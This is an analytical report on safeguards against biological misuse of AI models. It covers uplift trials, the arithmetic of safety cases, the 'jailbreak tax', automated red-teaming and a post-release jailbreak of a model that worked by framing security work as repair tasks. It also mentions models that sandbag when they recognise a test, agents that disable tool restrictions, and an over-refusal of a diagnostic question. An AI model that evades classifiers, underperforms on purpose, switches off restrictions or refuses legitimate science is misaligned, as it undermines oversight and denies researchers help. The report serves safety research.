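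The last row of the table matters for safety cases, which rely heavily on expert estimates. The forecasters predicted that people with AI would succeed about five times as often as they actually did. They also overestimated the group without AI, so they probably misjudged how hard the work was as well as how much the models would help. This error would have made a developer too cautious, but the next one could have the opposite effect.

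### How both results can be true

A novice in a laboratory needs more than correct answers. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write the questions in tests such as SecureBio's, in technical terms a novice wouldn't know to use. A novice may also fail to notice a wrong answer or not know what to ask next. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video shows what healthy cells or careful handling look like.

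The models also made mistakes. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, saying they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts to find out how much this mattered. They looked at the DNA task, where the first step is to choose the right materials from a list, which a person can do entirely at a computer.

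Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, many asked for wrong ones along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. The original coding counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the correct materials. Since only 12 finished the task, most seemed to have failed for lack of practical skill. On the new count, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

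This roughly doubles the apparent success rate of the hands-on step. The 29 may have been the more careful or able participants, so the others might not have done as well with the correct plan. Even so, 31 of the 60 made an error that a better model could have prevented. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts, so the trial's result will become less reassuring as models improve. Active Site scheduled a second trial for later in 2026. Until its results are out, any estimate of how much a current model helps novices in the laboratory has to be extrapolated from models that are more than a year old.

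Studies of novices may also miss the people who would gain most from AI. Hindustan Times reports that Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people with advanced biology degrees to gain more. Anthropic's own tests partly support her. Experts with doctorates who used its models Mythos and Opus worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than experts with only the internet. But every plan contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas, and one evaluator noted that Mythos had suggested steps that would guarantee failure.

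Legitimate scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Alarmed experts and their critics

Some specialists who test chatbots for the companies think the danger is already serious. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises their accounts in the New York Times. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said one chatbot described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment, pointed out a weakness in a transit system, and gave him steps he "hadn't thought to ask" about. The company added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, said chatbots had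 combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning for him. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

These reports show that safeguards let through material they were probably meant to stop. They don't show uplift, because Relman and Esvelt could judge the answers with knowledge that most attackers lack, and nobody compared the answers with what a search would have found. But the companies' reply is also incomplete, because public information can still be hard to find and put together, and an answer that picks out the relevant parts saves an attacker work. Laboratory trials don't measure this kind of planning. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made enough sarin to attack the Tokyo subway in 1995 but dispersed it badly, so the attack killed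 14 people when it could have killed hundreds or thousands. Help with planning might have mattered more to the cult than help with chemistry.

Sceptics stress how many steps have to go right. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. In her view, AI helps with the research and planning, while most of the remaining steps need equipment, materials and trained people.

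Her arithmetic can also support the opposite conclusion. If AI made one of the seven steps certain, the chance of success would only double, from 0.8% to 1.6%. If it raised every step from 50% to 60%, the chance would more than triple, to 2.8%. The sceptical case therefore depends on AI helping with few of the steps. The trial offers some evidence against this, since the group with AI was slightly ahead on almost every task. However, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, kept the tasks separate and left out everything an attacker would have to do afterwards. The steps in a real project are also not independent, since a skilled team is likely to do well at all of them, and it can repeat any that fail.

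The other doubt is that people with the skill to carry out a biological attack hardly ever want to. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet its deadliest modern attack with a biological weapon remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that motive and skill rarely coincide, but fears that AI will give the skill to malicious people who now lack it. For example, suppose that 100 people would like to carry out such an attack and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having the ability. The expected number who could do it is 0.1. If AI raised that chance to one in a hundred, the expected number would rise to 1 without anyone becoming more malicious.

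Forecasters expect the danger to grow more slowly than novices' skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double. The same forecasters had overestimated the first trial's results, so their figure is little more than considered opinion, but a doubled risk of a pandemic would still be very serious.

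### What a larger harm does to the tolerable risk

The usual way to weigh a rare disaster is by its expected loss:

expected loss = chance of failure × harm if it fails

If the harm is ten times as large and the acceptable expected loss stays the same, the tolerable chance of failure falls to a tenth. By the rule of three, supporting that smaller chance takes ten times as many random trials without a failure.

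Suppose a developer will accept one expected death for every ten attempted attacks. For simplicity, suppose also that every attacker who gets past the safeguards succeeds.

| Deaths in a successful attack | Tolerable chance of getting past the safeguards | Clean random trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

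The trials in the last row would cost about $110 million at the price per variant that FAR.AI paid when it searched Grok 4.5 for jailbreaks. They would still provide no evidence about attackers who choose their methods skillfully.

Evidence on uplift can greatly loosen these requirements. If only one in a hundred of those who get past the safeguards can build the weapon, every tolerable chance in the table becomes a hundred times larger. The developer in the first row would then need no safeguards to stay within its limit, while the one in the last row would still need 300,000 clean trials. A finding that models give little practical help can therefore show that safeguards are unnecessary for modest harms without showing the same for catastrophic ones.

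Critics of such reasoning call it "Pascal's mugging" because it would let anyone justify any sacrifice by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends paying more attention to unlikely dangers when the stakes are higher, replies that the probabilities claimed for AI disasters are far from tiny. That reply is less convincing for biological misuse, where some experts do think the chance is tiny. The paper argues more convincingly that a decision-maker has to choose even when the only available probabilities are rough and disputed, and that doing nothing is one of the choices. The expected loss also has to include losses from the precaution itself, which limits how much sacrifice a merely imaginable disaster can justify.

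### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identified a further problem with very small probabilities. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, the number holds only if their argument is sound. The actual probability also has to include the case where it isn't:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

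Suppose a developer's safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. Reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the case contains a serious flaw and that, if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, eleven times the developer's figure. The possibility that the case is flawed contributes 10 in a million, and the possibility that it is sound contributes 0.99 in a million.

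The developer would therefore gain more by guarding against a flaw in its argument than by lowering the calculated risk further. If it improved its safeguards until the calculated risk was one in a billion, the total would fall only from 11 to 10 in a million. If it halved the chance of a flaw by having outsiders check the argument, the total would fall to 6 in a million. It could do about as well by halving the damage a flaw would cause, for instance by monitoring accounts in a way that would still work if its main assumptions about the classifiers were wrong.

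Assuming a 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of drug administrations, even though they have strong reasons to be careful. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

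Ord and colleagues recommend looking for flaws separately in an argument's theory, model and calculations. In a safety case for biological misuse, the theory might be that an attacker needs many answers over several months. The model might treat a safeguard as a delay that makes some attackers give up. The calculations turn this into a number. They can contain errors, as the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues does in one of its formulas. If the theory has a 98% chance of being adequate, the model 95% and the calculations 99%, the argument has about a 92% chance of being sound. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk is about 79 in a million.

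Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, the true risk could be lower than the estimate as well as higher, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case, in which a physicist, asked about the danger of a particle collider creating a destructive black hole, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that he or his colleagues had overlooked something was far larger than that.

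No argument can rule out its own failure, but a developer can strengthen a safety case by adding a second argument that could not fail for the same reason as the first. If each of the two has a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in ten thousand, and the total in the example falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1. A developer has this advantage if it can argue both that its model lacks the skill to design novel weapons and that its safeguards hold, as long as the two arguments don't depend on the same evidence. It loses the first argument once the model gains that skill.

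The correction also matters when the estimated risk is not tiny. Suppose a model would add one successful attack a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them, and the developer's limit is 0.2. If the safeguards have a probability q of doing nothing, the expected number of added attacks a year is 0.1 + 0.9q. This exceeds the limit once q is above 11%, so the developer has to be at least 89% sure of its argument that the safeguards work. A safety case that depends on ten independent claims, each held with 95% confidence, supports only about 60% confidence overall.

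### Why mistakes in biology are hard to correct

In most fields, people eventually learn from failures that they were overconfident. A company whose fraud filter misses too much, for example, loses money and repairs the filter. Biological attacks are so rare that a developer can't learn this way. If a model adds an average of 0.1 successful attacks a year, there is an 82% chance that it adds none in two years. At 0.3 a year, the chance is still 55%. By the time the record was long enough to distinguish these rates, the developer would have replaced the model several times.

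The lack of known cases proves little. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. This counts against the claim that such projects are already common, but we would also expect no such evidence if the yearly chance of one were a few per cent.

Developers also can't easily test whether an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times notes that making parts of a weapon to prove this would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Microsoft researchers designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences for dangerous pathogens to show that companies' screening could miss them, but did not make any of the sequences to check whether they worked. They had been warned that doing so might look like weapons development. Safety cases in biology therefore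 rely on harmless substitutes more than those for cyberattacks, where a tester can break into a copy of a real network.

A company can repair a classifier within hours, but it can't take back what users have already learned, and nobody can recall a contagious organism after its release. Sarin harms the people it reaches and then disperses, whereas a virus that passes between people can go on causing harm long after the attacker has stopped. Smallpox, which Europeans brought to the Americas, killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520.

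Only some biological weapons spread from person to person, which makes the average harm very hard to estimate. Suppose that 99 of every 100 successful attacks killed ten people and the other one killed a million. The average would be about 10,000 deaths per attack, nearly all from the worst one. A developer that judged the harm from a typical case, such as the anthrax letters, would underestimate it a thousandfold. If the rare case were one in a thousand, the average would be about 1,000, and the developer could not determine from any historical record which rate was right.

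### The cost of blocking too much

Caution also has drawbacks, and biologists already complain that safeguards stop ordinary work. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher describes asking several models about a method that removes human cells from patient samples so that laboratories can identify the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%.

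This was one question and one judge, so the marks are weak evidence about the models in general. The refusal is still a clear false positive, because the question was about diagnosing disease. The same researcher found earlier Claude models erratic. In a single week, Opus had refused to explain the structure of DNA or a basic term in sequence analysis but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Such a safeguard wastes researchers' time without clearly hindering an attacker.

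Delay would matter most in an outbreak. CBS News' *CDC's acting director says hantavirus is not "a five-alarm fire bell"* describes one in the spring of 2026, when at least three people died after hantavirus spread on a cruise ship. The strain can pass between people, and American health officials monitored 18 returning passengers. Officials doing this work urgently need to know how a virus spreads, how it changes and what stops it. A classifier that filters by topic alone could easily block their questions along with the dangerous ones it was built to block.

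Slower research can also lead to deaths, though nobody will be able to identify the victims. SFist reports that some scientists fear tighter limits would hold back drug discovery, and the research involved often resembles the work that others fear. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Such viruses might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

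The expected-loss argument applies here as well. Suppose a wide safety margin blocks a million legitimate requests a year and each block delays a scientist by ten minutes. Scientists then lose about 167,000 hours a year, or more than 80 years of full-time work. If the margin also lowers the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in a million, it saves one expected life a year. Eighty years of biomedical research might well save more than that, in which case the margin does more harm than good. If it lowers the chance by one in ten thousand, it saves 100 expected lives a year and is probably worth the lost time. To justify a block, a developer therefore has to estimate how much it reduces the risk, as well as how bad the catastrophe would be. The developer can also reduce the lost time by giving vetted scientists access to what it blocks for others.

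Developers are more likely to hear about a safeguard that blocks a legitimate user than about one that fails to stop an attacker. An attacker who gets a useful answer tells nobody, but a biologist whose question is blocked complains and may move to a competitor, and the company can count thousands of such cases. A company that adjusts its classifiers mainly in response to user complaints will therefore tend to keep loosening them, and its usage data may not show when it has gone too far.

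## How should the demands on safeguards change as models grow more capable?

Safeguards can become inadequate even when nobody loosens them. Suppose a red team spends 40 hours trying and failing to get past a classifier, and a year later the company uses the same classifier on a stronger model. Anyone who gets past it now receives better help, attackers have stronger AI models of their own to search for a jailbreak, and the new model may operate laboratory software that the red team never tried.

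### What an attacker gets from a jailbreak

A prompt convoluted enough to get past a safeguard may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that two successful attacks made Claude Opus 4 less accurate, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. If this loss were large and dependable, a developer could count it as another layer of protection.

The tax is hard to measure on real weapons questions, because few people can mark the answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or mathematics. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded sums to mention things like bombs or drugs, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. They then jailbroke each model, marked the questions it answered, and calculated:

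jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy without safeguards

A model that gets 90% right normally and 45% right when jailbroken loses half its accuracy, a tax of 50%. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement at Anthropic on newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would.

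| | Nikolić and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 in three sizes, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 8, mostly from academic papers | 28, mostly from bounty hunters and professional red-teamers |
| Questions | Biosecurity and mathematics | Five sets of science questions, mostly biology |
| Tax | From almost nothing to 92%, depending on the attack; up to 26% for Claude | 33.1% on average for Haiku 4.5; 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort |
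| Effect of a more capable model | No clear reduction | A much smaller tax |

The results in the last row seem to conflict because the two teams used different kinds of attack. In the first study, the attacks that degraded answers most had another language model rewrite the prompt, and a larger target model cannot restore details that the rewriting lost or blurred. In the second, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the text by encoding it. Weak models often failed because they couldn't read the encoded text, while stronger ones could. Even in the first study, an attacker who picked the right method got answers almost as good as the model's usual ones.

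A jailbroken Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort also outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets. So someone who jailbroke the newer model would have got more from it than a legitimate user got from a model released months earlier.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so the average accuracy loss across all of them is not the most useful figure. To measure the loss from those that still work, Zhu and colleagues ran each jailbreak with 25 harmful biology prompts on three guarded models. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that AISI published in February 2026, got between 92% and 100% of the prompts past the classifier and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. The next best jailbreak got 84% through on two of the models and reduced accuracy by 10–14%. Versions of the automated attack that evaded the classifier more thoroughly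 did not make the answers any worse.

This small test covered only the classifier, not account bans or human reviewers. Still, Zhu and colleagues work for the company whose classifier the attack beat, and they advise developers not to assume in a safety case that a jailbreak will make the model much less capable. Their advice seems right, at least for single questions.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on long projects. The loss was larger on questions that need more reasoning, and in a preliminary trial on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% of its performance. If a project needs ten correct steps in a row and a jailbreak lowers the chance of each by 7.7%, the chance of completing all ten falls to 45% of what it was. With a 2% reduction, the loss the automated attack caused in Opus 4.6, it falls only to 82%, and an attacker who notices an error can repeat the step.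 In cybersecurity, however, long tasks may not protect defenders. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found jailbreaks that worked throughout long hacking tasks and seemed to leave the model's performance intact.

### Attackers with better models

Attackers can use AI models too, and the models available to them keep improving. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this improvement in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models and used them to attack 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. They rated the capability of attackers and targets by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

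Attackers with higher exam scores succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target's score passed the attacker's. For a typical target, the fitted relationship is

ln(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73 × [ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))] − 0.79

where s is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds, a is the attacker's exam score and t is the target's. Take a target that scores 80%. An attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the strongest in the study, should succeed on 9% of requests. One that also scores 80% should succeed on 31%, and one that scores 88% on 56%. The target and its safeguards are the same in all three cases, so a test that reported 9% would have gone out of date purely because somebody released a better attacker.

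For this reason, Panfilov and colleagues want developers to retest their existing systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears, which could happen often. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tasks. If open-weight models catch up at jailbreaking at a similar pace, attackers will be able to use one as capable as a hosted model within about half a year of the hosted model's launch. The pace may differ, though, because the attacking models' success in the study tracked their knowledge of the social sciences more closely than their knowledge of science and mathematics.

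The exact percentages also shouldn't be applied to a model behind strong classifiers. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than expected from their exam scores, probably because of unusually heavy safety training, and the fitted curve excludes them. A developer that invests enough in safety can evidently do better than the trend.

The other half of the finding, that more capable targets resist better, is less certain. In data from a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, Davies found that a model's score on a science exam accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it withstood attack. In Panfilov and colleagues' data, without the four outliers, the target's score accounted for 83%. Much of the difference may be because the human competitors invented new tricks, while the attacking language models followed four published methods. Davies attributes the gains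 in robustness to deliberate spending on classifiers and special training. Developers therefore can't expect a model to be more robust just because it is more capable.

Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. If so, failed human attacks will be weaker evidence that a safeguard works, because an attacker with a strong AI model might have succeeded where the testers failed. Developers would then need to test with the best automated attackers they can build. OpenAI says it spent over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

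### Agents that use biological software

Most of the biology tests described so far involve only a conversation. An agent can also run programs, search databases and carry out a plan over many steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines how agents use specialised biological software, such as models trained on genomes that predict the effect of a genetic change. Using these tools normally takes expertise in both biology and computing, because a person has to choose the right tool, prepare the inputs, write small programs to connect the tools and interpret the results.

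An agent that does this work could let less skilled people use existing tools, which would increase the number of people who could cause harm. It could also help experts design or optimise something they could not have produced by hand, which would increase the harm a skilled person could cause. A refusal test that checks whether a chatbot will explain a method measures neither effect very well.

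Safeguards built for conversations may also miss misuse by agents. An agent's individual messages can all seem harmless when the warning signs lie in the combination of programs it runs and data it fetches, so the Frontier Model Forum wants separate monitoring for agents. It also cites experiments suggesting that restrictions built into a biological tool will rarely be enough, because an agent may ignore them or switch them off. Restricting who can get a tool is also less effective if an agent can rebuild the tool from a published paper. In October 2026, AISI published tests of whether leading coding agents can do this. In a related study, it found that removing dangerous data from protein models' training data worked well, but that further training might undo the effect.

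It is still unclear how much all this adds to the danger. The Forum's brief relies largely on expert opinion about what agents may soon do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models could retrieve the right genetic sequences from a database when given only general instructions. But they struggled to design a complete plasmid, a ring of DNA that laboratories use in genetic engineering, often because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. Newer models may well have overcome this.

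The same report shows that a model can become more useful after release without retraining. Developers and users build scaffolds, which are programs that give a model tools and break its work into steps. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised success on a software engineering test by almost 40% compared with the best model using a minimal scaffold, though the gap has since narrowed. A safeguard test at launch covers only the scaffolds and tools that exist at the time and that testers think to connect.

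A developer may also set its requirements too low because it underestimates the model. AISI has found that agents score higher when evaluators let them use more computing power, and acknowledges that it may generally underestimate how capable models are. Refusals can also hide ability, so SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. As of December 2025, AISI had seen models do this only when instructed to. But in April 2026, it reported that an agent inside a closed test environment had worked out which organisation was running it, so at least some systems can gather the clues they would need to recognise a test. If a developer misses an ability, it will measure its safeguards against the wrong threshold, and red-teaming won't reveal the mistake, however well it is done.

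### Have safeguards kept pace?

Safeguards have improved as well. AISI's best-known evidence is the comparison, described earlier, of two models' safeguards against biological misuse, which found a rise from ten minutes to seven hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this rise as a "roughly 40-fold improvement". More recent results, all from cybersecurity, are less encouraging.

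| Model | Domain | Time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model of the pair, 2024–2025 | Biology | About 10 minutes |
| Later model of the pair | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Cybersecurity | A few hours in some cases, with at least one found in every round before launch |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The article adds that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. Penligent reports that OpenAI blocked the specific attacks found on GPT-5.6, and that AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

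The factor of 40 needs some care. Davies mentions that his team broke the first model with a public attack they already knew, so the ten minutes cover only applying an existing method, while the seven hours include finding a new one. A developer could produce part of that increase just by blocking published attacks. The factor also compares only two chosen models. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that progress varies widely between companies and kinds of request. FAR.AI similarly found that Grok's biology safeguards improved from one version to the next while its others did not.

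Even if the second model's safeguards do take forty times as much effort to break, the risk doesn't necessarily fall to a fortieth. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues deals with people who spend more than two weeks on a project, or at least 80 working hours. The ten minutes needed for the first model is 0.2% of that time and the seven hours for the second is about 9%, so nearly everyone with time to break the first would have time to break the second. However, AISI's experts break safeguards for a living. If a novice needed ten times as long, the second model would take 70 hours, or nearly the whole two weeks, which might stop many novices. The value of the improvement therefore depends on how much slower novices are than AISI's staff, which is unknown because the published times don't include any novices.

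The harm a successful attacker could do has also grown. In AISI's tests, models first wrote feasible protocols for difficult laboratory work in late 2024. AISI also found that people with no scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus when they used AI as when they used only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol and hours of red-teaming have no common unit, so nobody can subtract one trend from the other to calculate the net change in risk.

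Each time the harm from a breach doubles, a developer must halve the share of attackers who get through to keep expected harm constant. How much more effort the safeguards must demand of attackers depends on how attackers give up. If half of those remaining quit every two weeks, each doubling of harm calls for two more weeks of delay. If the number still trying halves whenever the required effort doubles, that effort has to double too, for example from seven hours to 14. These targets are very different, and there are no good data on which assumption is closer to the truth.

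In cybersecurity the comparison is easier to make, and safeguards are falling behind. AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete alone had been doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. That spring and summer, its experts were still breaking the safeguards on new models in hours. In biology, the companies with the strongest safeguards have clearly made attacks harder, but the automated attack from February shows that computing time can replace some of the expert labour that these figures measure.

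### GovAI's proposed standard

Developers mostly decide for themselves how much stronger their safeguards should become. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposes a way to make those decisions comparable. It makes seven recommendations under four principles.

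| Principle | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Comparability across companies (two recommendations) | Report results on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, with false positives on harmless prompts. Report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. |
| Accounting for the deployment environment (one) | Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model. |
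| Treating safeguards as dynamic (two) | Specify how requirements tighten as biological uplift grows within a capability tier. Report how they reassess and update the safeguards after new findings. |
| Preserving legitimate scientific use (two) | Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable. Add other oversight wherever they relax the model's restrictions. |

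Requiring safeguards to tighten within a tier addresses a weakness in current frameworks. Capability thresholds are discrete, but uplift can grow gradually between them. A model that barely reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and one that falls just short of CB-2 are in the same tier, though the second could be far more helpful to a novice. If the developer designs its safeguards for the first model and doesn't strengthen them, they will be weakest relative to the danger just before the next threshold. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. That may have been reasonable for a modest improvement, but several modest improvements could add up to a large one without triggering stronger safeguards.

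### The same tier at two levels of uplift

In a hypothetical example of what GovAI's approach would require, models A and B are in the same tier because both give novices meaningful help with a known biological weapon. As in the earlier example, 100 people a year attempt an attack, each has a 1% chance of success without AI, and the developer will accept at most 0.2 added successes a year.

| | Model A | Model B |
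|---|---|---|
| Novice's chance of success with the model's full help | 2% | 5% |
| Added successes a year with no safeguards | 1 | 4 |
| Largest acceptable share of attackers who get help | 20% | 5% |
| Testers who would all have to fail to support that share | 14 | 59 |
| Added successes a year if 8% of attackers get help | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Both models have the same label, but B's safeguards are allowed to let through only a quarter as many attackers. They also need about four times as much testing, according to the exact form of the rule of three. A developer following GovAI's advice would publish something like the third row before training model B, so that it could not choose a convenient figure after seeing the test results.

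The last row shows why new findings should lead to a reassessment. Suppose a red team discovers that 8% of attackers can get past a classifier that both models share. A would stay well within the limit and need only a routine repair, while B would exceed it and need urgent action. A new uplift study could also prompt a reassessment, even if no one had found a jailbreak. If it showed that A actually raised a novice's chance to 5%, A would need B's safeguards at once.

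The developer would also have to judge each way of using the model separately. If customers can connect B to biological design tools, and this access raises a novice's chance of success to 10%, the acceptable share of attackers who get past the safeguards falls to about 2%. A test of the ordinary chat service would not be enough to justify that use, even though the model is the same. A's developer might be able to use reports on its performance after a jailbreak to show that the attacks that work on it spoil many of its answers, and could then assume that attackers get somewhat less help. The evidence from Zhu and colleagues suggests that the developer of a more capable model usually could not.

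To get from 20% to 5%, B's developer would probably have to widen its safety margin and block more harmless requests. As uplift grows, more of the work that biologists need is blocked, so trusted access becomes more important. If the developer loosens restrictions for vetted users, it would have to oversee them in other ways, for instance by reviewing their sessions more closely.

Reassessing safeguards after new findings works only if somebody produces those findings. Attackers' tools improve whether or not anyone checks, so each test result should also have an expiry date. When a developer publishes a result, it could name the model and classifier versions, the tools and scaffolds, and the strongest automated attacker that the testers used. The result would expire early if any of these changed, and otherwise after a fixed period. AISI's estimate of how quickly open-weight models catch up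 suggests that this period should be months rather than years.

GovAI notes that today's evaluations focus on the model and give little information about access controls or monitoring after release. It sketches how an evaluator could combine results from all the layers of safeguards into composite "safeguard levels" to judge whether a deployment is adequately protected against a particular kind of threat actor. A single level would be easier than a dozen separate scores to compare with a level of uplift.

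It is hard to choose how to combine ratings of individual safeguards into an overall rating, but an average would be a poor choice. When an attacker has to get past several layers in turn, a strong layer can make up for a weak one, as long as they don't fail together. When the attacker can choose between several services, they can pick the least protected one. A company with excellent safeguards on its website and poor ones on its programming interface should therefore get the lower rating for both. The rating should also vary with the attacker. For example, identity checks may stop a student acting on impulse but not a state programme that can supply false documents.

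Tightening safeguards within a tier also requires measuring uplift precisely enough to distinguish one model from another, which the best trial so far can't do. Hong and colleagues estimated that mid-2025 models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. If those ratios applied to a whole project in the example above, the developer could tolerate help reaching 50% of attackers under the central estimate, but only 12% at the top of the range. A cautious developer would have to use the stricter figure and block more legitimate work to meet it. One practical reason to fund a larger trial is that, if it ruled out the high values, the developer could justifiably relax the safeguards.

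## What should follow when a weakness is found after release?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on the model because of a narrower weakness, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

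### From launch to suspension

Like their 5.1 successors, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were one model with different safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, that without safeguards people could use the model's cybersecurity skills to cause serious damage. It therefore used classifiers to pass requests on some topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected attackers to try hard to get around them, since criminals could make money from the model's abilities. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of staff working on the problem.

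The US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams all attacked the safeguards before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* puts their combined effort at thousands of hours. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the company cited more than 1,000 hours at launch, so the two figures may count different groups of testers. Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks would exist and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

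Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable in its first days. Amazon's researchers found that the model would identify software flaws if they presented the task as ordinary repair work rather than a security review. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

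Accounts differ on how the government learned of the finding. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy mentioned it during a call with the White House about something else. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico report that officials had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

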